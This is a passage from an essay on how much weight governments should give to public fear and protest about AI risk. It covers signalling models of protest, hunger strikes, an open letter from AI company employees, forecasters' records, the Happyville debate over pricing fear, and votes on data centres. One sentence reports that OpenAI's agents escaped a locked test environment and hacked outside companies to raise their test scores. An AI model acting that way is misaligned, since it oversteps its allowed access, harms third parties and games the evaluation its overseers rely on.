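Only the activist moderates give the leader any information. She therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if the remainder exceeds a threshold.

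In a simplified example, a town has 30 extremists who will march against a chemical plant in any case, and 20 activist moderates who will march only if they have noticed something worrying, such as a smell or a sick dog. Each moderate has a 60 per cent chance of having noticed something worrying if the plant is dangerous, and a 40 per cent chance if it is safe. Each moderate who marches therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each one who stays at home divides them by 1.5. An extremist who marches leaves the odds unchanged, since he would have come anyway. Before the march, the mayor puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent, and she will close the plant if it rises above 30 per cent.

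| Marchers | Moderates among them | Chance that the plant is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 0.003% |
| 38 | 8 | 2% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% |
| 41 | 11 | 20% |
| 42 | 12 | 36% |

The mayor closes the plant if 42 people march and keeps it open if 41 do. If only the 30 extremists march, she should be much more confident than before that the plant is safe, however loudly they shout, because all 20 moderates have looked at the plant and stayed at home. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995) likewise treats people's decisions to abstain as information for the policymaker.

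The mayor must also know how many extremists there are. If she thinks there are 30 but there are really 34, she will infer that a march of 42 contains 12 moderates when it contains only 8. She will then put the danger at 36 per cent when it should be 2 per cent.

Lohmann (1994) applied the idea to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to hundreds of thousands by November, shortly before the Berlin Wall opened. Every East German had some personal experience of the regime, and the size of the crowds showed how many ordinary people, not only dissidents, found it intolerable. In *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, voters rather than a leader see how many people protest and revise their opinions before an election. In both cases, each person had a little of the information, and protest brought it together. It is less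 clear that ordinary people have such information about whether future AI systems will escape human control.

Rasmusen (1993) explains why a politician may look into an issue in response to a message with no content beyond "I want to change your mind very much!" The sender must expect further study to favour his side, since otherwise he would save his effort. So a protest can justify an afternoon of the politician's time even if it doesn't justify changing the law.

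### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside the London offices of Google DeepMind. Trazzi wanted the head of DeepMind to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. He ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, while Reichstadter continued for weeks.

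A hunger strike hurts, can do permanent damage and brings the striker no money, so it is hard to doubt that these men meant what they said, but they could still have been wrong. A leader who used Lohmann's model would ask whether they would have acted the same way if the evidence about AI had been more reassuring. In 2022, Reichstadter climbed a bridge in Washington and stayed there to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He seems willing to suffer a great deal for whatever he believes, which some people admire, but which makes his hunger strike less informative about AI. Trazzi had worked in AI safety research and so had more knowledge to pass on, though he could have shared it in writing.

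The strikers were also few. Millions of people had heard the warnings by then, so one would expect roughly a handful to risk their health over them whether or not the warnings were sound. Rasmusen's argument gives the strike more value, since an official who saw it could reasonably decide to read the arguments behind the warnings.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies are better placed than other protesters because they see systems the public has not seen. On 28 July 2026, a group of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who had signed by that day worked at companies building the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,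 OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives.

Signers risked very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, so his staff had no reason to fear for their jobs. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI also supported the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

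The statement did not clearly go against the signers' interests either. If one company slows down alone, it loses ground to its rivals, so each company has a reason to race even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An arrangement that bound every company would remove the disadvantage of slowing down. The signers might still lose money if the whole industry slowed and their shares fell, but they had not yet asked for a slowdown.

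Nolan describes the staff as asking for help in building the tools that a slowdown would need, in case one ever becomes necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes the request sound stronger by beginning with staff urging the government to slow the pace of AI development. But it also quotes the aim as tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could consistently sign that, just as people with no particular fear of fire buy extinguishers. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders don't regard the danger as a fantasy, but weak evidence that they think it likely.

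A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a test. If many people signed because of that news, they were responding to one event that the public also knew about, so their signatures added their professional opinion of what it meant but little inside information.

Another letter from 2026 carried more risk for its signers, who were publicly opposing something their own companies might be about to do. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI called for limits on military uses of AI while, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* explains, their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up a government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. But opposition to military AI can rest on moral conviction as much as on factual belief,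 so the signers' courage is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### A resignation

In September 2026 NDTV reported that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. By leaving before he fully owned his shares, Coxon acted against his financial interest and gave up something that most signers of an open letter never put at risk. He had also worked inside a leading company. By these standards, his warning is stronger evidence than a signature on an open letter.

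Still, anyone who leaves early for any reason gives up unvested equity, and skilled AI researchers can find well-paid work elsewhere. Speaking out can carry a separate cost. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares he already owned, which he said were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He could have left quietly and kept them, so his willingness to lose them was a measure of how much he wanted to be free to speak. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares.

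A single resignation is also weak evidence unless we know how many to expect. Suppose that at a company of 1,000 people, an average of three a year would resign in public if what they saw at work was alarming, and an average of one if it was reassuring. Exactly one public resignation in a year would be about two and a half times as likely if what they saw was reassuring, while exactly three would be nearly four times as likely if it was alarming. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Newspapers report the person who left and not the hundreds who stayed. Some of those who stayed may be afraid too but think they can do more good inside, so their silence is harder to interpret than the moderates' absence from the march.

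### Many voices or few

People who work on AI safety often know one another, read the same essays and attend the same events, so they may hold fewer independent opinions than one would expect from a group of that size.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows the difficulty. The leaders had gathered for an event on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. A commenter objected that the group was heavily selected for people who already shared a particular outlook, and an organiser agreed that this was fair for an event on that subject. Commenters also pointed out that some people answered the survey after reading widely read memos for the event, which had stressed the danger of a small group using AI to seize power. The organiser replied that the memos had influenced the answers less than the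 critics implied.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose n people each estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates is then worth as much as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 1,200 people and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 9.9. The first hundred of them are already worth 9.2, so the other 1,100 together add less than one independent opinion.

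The same goes for the people who are not worried. If the ninety doubters in the hundred-person example take their views from a few newspapers, they may count as only five independent people. If each of those five is right 60 per cent of the time, the ten worried people, if independent of each other, would each need to be right only 55 per cent of the time to balance them. If the ten were all repeating one opinion, it would need to be right 88 per cent of the time.

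People can also agree because they have looked at the same facts and understood them. Astronomers learn from the same textbooks, but their agreement counts as more than one opinion because they also make their own observations and try to catch each other's mistakes. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" come from several competing companies and work with different systems, so their agreement should be stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of people from one reading group. How much stronger depends on whether they were worried before they took their jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and a company like that attracts people who already share those concerns.

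### Whether worried forecasters predicted AI better

A record of past predictions would be better evidence of competence than sacrifice is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in those threats and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that the two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion.

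By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' probabilities with what happened on four measures of AI progress: three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Measure | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
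| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, underestimated it more. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counted as one piece of evidence, they are about three times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65, the product of the four rows' ratios.

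That counts in favour of the worried group, but the rest of the record supports them less. Across all the settled questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The more accurate individuals were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks, including AI, than the less accurate ones. The specialists were also further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. These were different specialists from the ones on AI, but the result suggests that experts may expect their own field to advance quickly whether or not it does. If so, the AI specialists were partly lucky that their field did.

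Individual members of both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups still did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored worse than about 97 per cent of the tournament's participants. If judgements of danger showed a similar gap, log-odds weighting would count most voters' judgements much less than the experts', whether or not the experts were worried.

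Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later survey, describes 421 forecasters recruited largely through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI ability were good overall. For instance, they expected the best system to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7. But those who expected AI to surpass people in this way by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, and the survey had no comparison group of people who were not very worried.

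The forecasters were less accurate about events outside the tests. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can usually tell how few others know it, whereas these forecasters overestimated how many people shared their concerns.

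### From progress to catastrophe

Predicting that AI will improve quickly is different from predicting that it will kill everyone. An estimate of the danger combines at least two others, the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a worried person puts these at 50 and 10 per cent, and a doubter at 10 and 1 per cent. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 5 and 0.1 per cent. If the record persuades the doubter to raise the first figure to 50 per cent, his estimate of catastrophe rises to 0.5 per cent, which is still a tenth of the worried person's.

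The record so far bears mainly on the speed of progress. It is a reason to listen to the specialists when they say that powerful AI may come soon, but it doesn't test their claims about what will happen afterwards. Waiting won't settle those claims quickly either. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent, decades without one would be only weak evidence against her estimate, and if one did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

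Predictions about how AI systems behave would be more useful. The AI Digest's forecasters gave a 65 per cent chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models' ability to act independently, and it did. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which also happened, so even these worried forecasters put that chance too low. To learn whether worried people judge danger better than others, researchers would need to ask both groups such questions in advance. If the worried group had given a 40 per cent chance to an event like the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, and the unworried group 5 per cent, the escape would have favoured the worried group by a factor of eight, on a question much closer to the one that divides them.

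## The view that public fear counts even when it is mistaken

Some economists and lawyers think that a government should take account of public fear whether or not the danger is real. If tests showed that worried people judge danger no better than anyone else, their worry would not be evidence about AI, but they would still be worried. The standard example of this view is about drinking water.

### Happyville

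Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asks readers to imagine being Director of Environmental Protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance has got into the water supply, and every resident thinks it may be why cancer is unusually common there. The residents insist on an expensive treatment system, and the Director knows that each of them would pay $1,000 a year for it.

The ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance. They found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They cannot prove that it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on it. The Director has explained all this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust government officials and are still frightened. Portney asks whether the annual benefits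 of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero or something in between.

The case for $1,000,000 is that economists generally measure a benefit by what people would pay for it. They do not usually check whether people who buy vitamins are right about what vitamins do. If the system costs $600 a year for each resident, all of them would rather pay than go without. A Director who refuses prevents a thousand adults from buying something they all want, and nobody outside the town gains from this.

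The case for giving the fear no weight is that the system improves nobody's health. Suppose each resident thinks the water has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her each year. Paying $1,000 to remove that risk is reasonable, since it values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The residents estimate that the system saves one life every ten years, but the assessors estimate that it saves none. If the town could use the same money to fix a road junction where somebody dies every five years, spending it on the water out of fear would lead to more deaths.

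Portney then changes the story so that the substance comes from a factory, the $1,000 figure comes from a first-rate survey, and somebody sues the polluter. He asks whether readers who put the benefits at $1,000,000 a year would also make the polluter pay that much in annual damages. Someone who would let the residents spend their own money may well hesitate here, because the factory has made nobody ill. The damages would also depend on the factory's reputation, since a factory whose neighbours trusted it would owe nothing for the same leak. On the other hand, the factory put something in people's water without asking them and could have foreseen their fear. That is a reason to make it pay something, though not necessarily what people would pay to avoid cancer.

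Limits on AI are more like the lawsuit than the treatment system, because much of the burden would fall on people who may not share the fear, such as developers and patients waiting for new medicines.

### Populist and paternalist regulators

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two Directors who both want the best for residents who fear their water is unsafe. A populist Director judges what is best by the residents' beliefs, so he cleans the water. A paternalist Director judges by his own beliefs, and he thinks the water is safe. Salanié and Treich find that he may clean it too, because he has to allow for how the residents respond to his decision.

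Suppose the residents each spend $600 a year on bottled water because they are worried. The paternalist thinks this is a waste of $600,000. If a treatment system costs $400,000 a year and the residents would go back to drinking from the tap, cleaning the water leaves the town $200,000 better off, even though he believes there was nothing to remove. The argument fails if the residents distrust the system as much as they distrust the Director and keep buying bottled water.

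A government that considered AI safe could reason in the same way about some of its uses. If people were refusing accurate diagnoses because a computer had helped to make the diagnosis, a programme of independent tests might be worthwhile just to reassure patients. A paternalist has a weaker case for acting on fear of extinction, because nobody can avoid that danger by refusing to use a product. People may still respond in ways that harm them, for instance by saving nothing for their old age, and the paternalist would have to count that harm.

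### Fear as a cost

Fear makes people's lives worse even when it doesn't change what they do. In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the law professor Matthew Adler argues that American health and safety agencies should therefore count it when they weigh up a rule. They regularly count deaths, illnesses and injuries, but almost never fear. Adler proposes treating fear like a headache or a cough, which agencies already know how to price. Officials would estimate how many days of fear a rule would prevent and multiply by a standard price per day, based on surveys of what people would pay to avoid one. He rejects the objection that governments should ignore irrational fears, because a day of fear is unpleasant whether or not the danger is real.

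This gives Portney a figure between the two extremes. If each resident of Happyville has 40 bad days a year and a bad day costs $10, the fear costs $400 a person, or $400,000 in all. The Director should buy a system that ends the fear for $300,000, but not one that does so for $600,000, although the residents would gladly pay for either. The other $600 that each resident offers is for protection from cancer, which the system does not provide.

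The trouble is that a fake treatment system would relieve the same fear. An empty building that hummed might cost $20,000 and work until somebody discovered the trick. Most people would think this a disgraceful way to treat the residents, who asked for clean water, not peace of mind. Similarly, a person who fears an AI catastrophe would not be satisfied with a pill that took away her fear and left AI as it was. Her fear does her real harm, but she is campaigning about AI.

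Pricing fear would therefore give someone worried about human extinction much less influence than she wants. If ten million people each had 30 bad days a year because of AI, at $10 a day, the total would be $3 billion a year. That might justify some modest laws, provided they calmed people down. But a bad day has the same price whether people fear extinction or losing their jobs, so the calculation leaves out the billions of lives she is worried about.

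### Beliefs, values and the duel

The populist and the paternalist disagree about whose beliefs to use, but both could accept the residents' view of how bad it would be to get cancer. So a government can take its values from the public and its beliefs from elsewhere. The main reason to separate the two is that people can all want the same thing because their mistakes happen to favor it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. He will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, or about 83 per cent. Suppose each puts his own chance at 85 per cent.

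| | First man | Second man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first man wins | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Value if the first man wins | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| Value if the second man wins | −5 | 1 | −2 |
| Value of the duel | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 |

Both men prefer the duel to no duel, since each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from it. But they cannot both be 85 per cent likely to win, and if they had similar beliefs, at least one of them would back out. An observer who averages their beliefs and their values separately gets −2 whatever he believes about who will win, because one of the men will die either way. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement does not give society a reason to approve of the duel, but they do not conclude that anyone should stop it.

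The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country with a fast-growing neighbour across a river. Some of its people want a bridge because they expect it to sweep away their backward way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no change to their way of life. Mongin argues that an international organisation offering to pay for the bridge should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it, because preferences alone do not justify a decision and the reasons behind these ones contradict each other.

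The politics of AI could easily produce cases like the bridge. Suppose a campaigner and a company both support a law that requires licences for advanced AI. The campaigner values slower development at 10 and faster development at −10, and she is 80 per cent sure the law will slow development. The company's values are the reverse, and it is 80 per cent sure the law will drive out its competitors and let it move faster. If the law costs each of them 1, each expects to gain 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. An official who averages their beliefs and their values gets a 50 per cent chance of a slowdown and a value of 0 whether or not it happens, so by that reckoning the law brings only its costs.

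The official's method has thus rejected a law that everyone wants, and no improvement to the method can remove the conflict entirely. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. It also requires the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when everybody prefers another. It proves that a procedure can meet all these conditions only if the group copies one member's beliefs.

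Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by weakening the last condition. In their version, the group must follow what its members agree on only when the members also agree about how likely each outcome is. The group's probabilities are then a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its values are a weighted sum of their values.

### Whose beliefs count in Happyville

The residents' unanimity is not spurious, because they agree both that the water is dangerous and that cancer is bad. They disagree with the assessors about the danger, so their case depends on how much weight each side's beliefs receive, which the theorem by Gilboa and colleagues leaves open.

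If the 1,000 residents and the ten assessors all have equal weight, the average risk is 0.99 in 10,000, so the assessors make almost no difference. If the assessors together have 90 per cent of the weight, the average falls to 1 in 100,000 and the benefit to $100 a resident, or $100,000 for the town. Only the assessors ran the tests, so it makes sense to give them most of the weight, and perhaps nearly all of it.

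Even a belief that everyone shares can be a poor guide, as Mongin shows with an urn in which one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. Each then judges how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Only someone who drew a white ball will think this unlikely, because the other ball is probably black. So if both people think it unlikely, both must have drawn white balls, and an observer who knows their opinions but saw neither ball can be certain that the number is even.

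*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition. Even when people agree about the probabilities, following their agreement may go against what they would all prefer if they pooled their private information.

A Director should ask the residents for their evidence as well as their opinions. One family may know of three odd illnesses in the same street, and another may know what a closed factory used to bury there. The assessors have shown only that one substance is almost certainly harmless. They have not explained why cancer is more common in Happyville than elsewhere. The higher rate may be due to chance, but the residents may be right that something is causing it, even if it isn't the water.

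### Sunstein against Kahan

The law professor Cass Sunstein wants experts to check public fear before governments act on it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2007) explains how a fear can grow without new evidence. People tend to judge an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. Some people repeat a warning because those around them seem to believe it, and some because they do not want to look callous. Each repetition makes the examples easier to remember, so the danger seems more plausible and more people repeat the warning. A person with little information may be acting rationally by going along with the others, but a whole town can end up believing something that hardly anyone has checked.

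Activists and companies can start this process on purpose. Environmental groups publicise disasters, and businesses publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but they want to protect civil servants from sudden mass demands for new rules and to give the public easy access to a database of scientific information about risks.

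Sunstein developed these ideas in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues attacked the book in a long review, *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people's beliefs about danger depend on their ideas of a good society. People who dislike inequality more readily believe that industry is poisoning them than people who admire private enterprise do. If so, experts who dismiss a fear of nuclear power as a mistake may be overruling people's values without noticing.

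In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein accepted that values influence what people believe about risks, but he still thought governments should respond to people's values and not to their factual errors. On his account, someone who distrusts big energy companies is free to say so and vote accordingly, but a regulator should not therefore pretend that reactors are more likely to explode than they are.

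Others doubt that values explain the fear. Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, written before this exchange, discusses the similar claim that experts count deaths while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether it threatens future generations and whether they trust the people in charge. A well-known list of 19 such factors associated with public concern does not include the amount of harm to expect. Margolis finds it hard to believe that people care so little about likely harm. He suspects that they often sense danger first and find reasons afterwards.

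In 1986, for example, a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the local press covered it intensively because people already found the cargo frightening. Cars were killing more than 40,000 Americans a year when Margolis was writing, and most people were fairly relaxed about them. The usual explanation is that driving is voluntary, but this is weakened by the fact that drivers don't choose to meet drunk drivers. Margolis also doubts that distrust explains much, because polls showed that Americans still trusted doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from panels of them had little effect. If he is right, the people of Happyville may distrust their Director partly because he tells them something they cannot believe.

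Surveys that find a correlation between people's fears and their values cannot show which came first. The test for separating interests from beliefs also applies here. If a woman accepted the experts' figures about nuclear power and still opposed it because she did not want a few large companies to control the electricity supply, her objection would rest on her values, and Sunstein and Kahan could agree that it should count. If the figures changed her mind, her objection had rested on a mistake. But people whose values shape their beliefs may never accept the figures, which is a problem for Kahan's view. Sunstein's view has the problem that experts have values too, and may be just as slow to notice how those values affect their own beliefs.

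### Vaccines and nuclear power

A rule that gives weight to public fear of AI even if that fear is mistaken must give the same weight to other mistaken fears. Many parents have feared that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 Danish children and reported in 2019 that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated children. A populist Director in a town of frightened parents would stop vaccinating anyway, and some children would catch measles as a result.

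Pricing fear is less vulnerable to this objection, because the fear is only one cost among several. Suppose that ending vaccination would spare 1,000 families anxiety valued at $400 each, or $400,000 in all, and that 100 children would then catch measles. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, between one and three of every 1,000 infected children die. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is between $1 million and $3 million. That exceeds the $400,000, so an official who uses Adler's method should continue the vaccinations, even while sympathizing with the parents.

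Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much harm can result when a government acts on public fear. Under strong public pressure after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government sped up the closure of the country's nuclear power stations, and power companies burned more coal and gas instead. In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The closures reassured many Germans, but it is hard to believe that the reassurance was worth so many lives.

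Someone who fears AI may answer that good evidence supports her fear, whereas the evidence is against parents who fear vaccines. This may be true, but it changes her argument. She is now saying that her fear deserves weight because it is probably justified, and that argument would not help the people of Happyville.

The populist rule also gives misplaced calm the same weight as misplaced fear. Margolis mentions smoking and seat belts as cases where experts were worried and the public was hard to persuade. If Happyville's water were poisonous and its residents were unconcerned, a populist Director would leave it untreated. People who warn of a danger that most others do not feel should therefore be wary of the rule, because they have more to lose than to gain from a government that follows public feeling.

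### How AI differs from Happyville

Portney's story works because he tells readers the fear is almost certainly groundless. No panel of experts agrees that the risk of an AI catastrophe is nil. His assessors could also test the substance at much higher doses than anyone would ever drink, but nobody can run an equivalent test on an AI system that does not exist yet. It would therefore be wrong for legislators to treat campaigners against AI like residents of Happyville, and equally wrong for campaigners to cite Happyville in support of their influence, because the case for listening to its residents assumes they are mistaken.

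Happyville's residents are also unanimous. Salanié and Treich (2005) note in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that real people's perceptions of environmental and health risks often differ from one another's as well as from those of the best experts. A populist government would have to decide whose fear of AI to act on. If it averaged everyone's risk estimates, a few very high ones could determine the result, as in the hundred-person example.

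People who are not afraid of AI may also be willing to pay for precaution. Portney's assessors would pay nothing to clean the water because they think it is already safe, but someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at only one in a thousand would still accept a cheap enough precaution. One can therefore argue for cheap precautions without appealing to anyone's fear.

The story would be closer to AI if the assessors disagreed. Suppose five of the ten said the substance was harmless and the other five said it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each resident every year. If the Director trusted them all equally, he would put the risk at 1 in 20,000. Removing the substance would be worth $500 to each resident, or $500,000 to the town, so he should buy a treatment system for $400,000 even if no resident had ever worried about the water.

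## What drives strong feeling about AI in practice

Everyone in Happyville feared the tap water for the same reason. Real campaigns about AI bring together farmers, actors, bereaved parents and computer scientists, who may want similar laws for different reasons. Psychologists have studied for decades why people care about political issues, and their findings help somewhat in telling those reasons apart.

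### Why people come to care about an issue

Most people care little about most policies, but *Pockets of responsibility in the American electorate* (Krosnick, Berent and Boninger, 1994) argues that each citizen has a few policy attitudes that matter to her personally. *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (Krosnick, 1988) reanalyses data on American presidential elections and finds that voters give these attitudes extra weight when they choose a candidate. Earlier researchers had expected this result but found little support for it.

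In *Origins of Attitude Importance* (1995), the same three psychologists found three sources of an attitude's importance. The issue may affect a person's own life, matter to a group or person she identifies with, or touch values she holds dear. Only the first is an interest in the ordinary sense. Believing that a danger is likely is not one of the three sources, but it can make an issue important in all three ways. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone sees a threat to herself, to her children and to everything she values. If a pollster asked why she cared, she might truthfully answer "because it affects me", and the pollster would record her as self-interested.

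David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in 1991 and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on political opinions. In the 1970s, for example, white parents whose children might be bused to a racially mixed school were hardly more opposed to busing than other white people, whereas attitudes to race made a large difference. Self-interest matters more when a policy has large and obvious effects on a person. Smokers, for instance, are much more hostile than non-smokers to cigarette taxes and smoking bans.

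Self-interest may matter more for what people do than for what they think. John Sivacek and William Crano studied Michigan students in 1978, when the state was about to vote on raising the drinking age to 21. Most students of every age opposed the change, but nearly half of those who would lose the right to drink for longest agreed to telephone voters when asked, compared with about one in eight of those the change would not affect. So a survey that measures only which side people are on could miss most of the influence of their interests.

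### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres fits this pattern well. Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security company, counted 142 local groups in 24 American states between May 2024 and March 2025. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 groups were active in 49 states. Opponents blocked or delayed projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025, although the delayed projects may still go ahead.

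According to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 46 of the 47 measures decided by 13 November went against data centres. Voters decided 41 of them on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on that day voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported data centres. The one measure that did not go against data centres was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review large developments.

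These 47 votes are not a fair sample of American towns, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody has organised a campaign. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) stresses that 21 of the 40 results against data centres on 3 November came from Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that companies are planning or building more than 200 projects in the state, the fifth-highest number in the country, so many Ohioans have a lot at stake. But Ohio also has a statewide coalition that helped more than a dozen communities write their measures, and some states with more projects had no such votes.

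Campaigns against data centres were fierce where they happened. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta. In Wilmington, about 80 per cent voted against each of four zoning changes, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

Opposition is also common where nobody plans to build anything. Gallup reported in May 2026 that about seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites a figure of 75 per cent from a survey that the news site Heatmap published in August. Respondents were asked to imagine being neighbours, so the results reveal little about how much they care when the site is a thousand miles away. Organisers tend to live closer.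 Barry Blankenship, who spoke to WVXU, started his group in Trenton, Ohio, after companies proposed two projects near his home. Like the Michigan students, he shares his opinion with many people who have done much less about it.

### Bills, noise and fear of AI

Residents' stakes in data centres depend partly on disputed facts. Ohioans complained to WVXU about noise, pollution, water and secrecy, but above all about electricity bills, which they expect data centres to raise. Some evidence supports them. Monitoring Analytics, which oversees the wholesale electricity market covering Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states, calculated that data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of guaranteeing enough power for 2025–26. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the area, though businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory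 and the consultancy Brattle found that prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster. One reason is that more customers can share the fixed cost of the wires. Both findings may be right, since they concern different years and different parts of the bill. A voter could reasonably believe either that a new data centre will cost her money or that it will not.

Some of the complaints are local and easy to check, while others concern AI in general.

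| Complaint | Who loses if it is true | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People within earshot | Measure it at an existing data centre |
| Higher electricity bills | Customers across the region | Study the costs of power stations and wires |
| AI will take people's jobs | People in certain occupations, wherever they live | Compare employment in those occupations over several years |
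| Technology companies have too much power | Almost everyone, to some extent | Only partly a question of fact |

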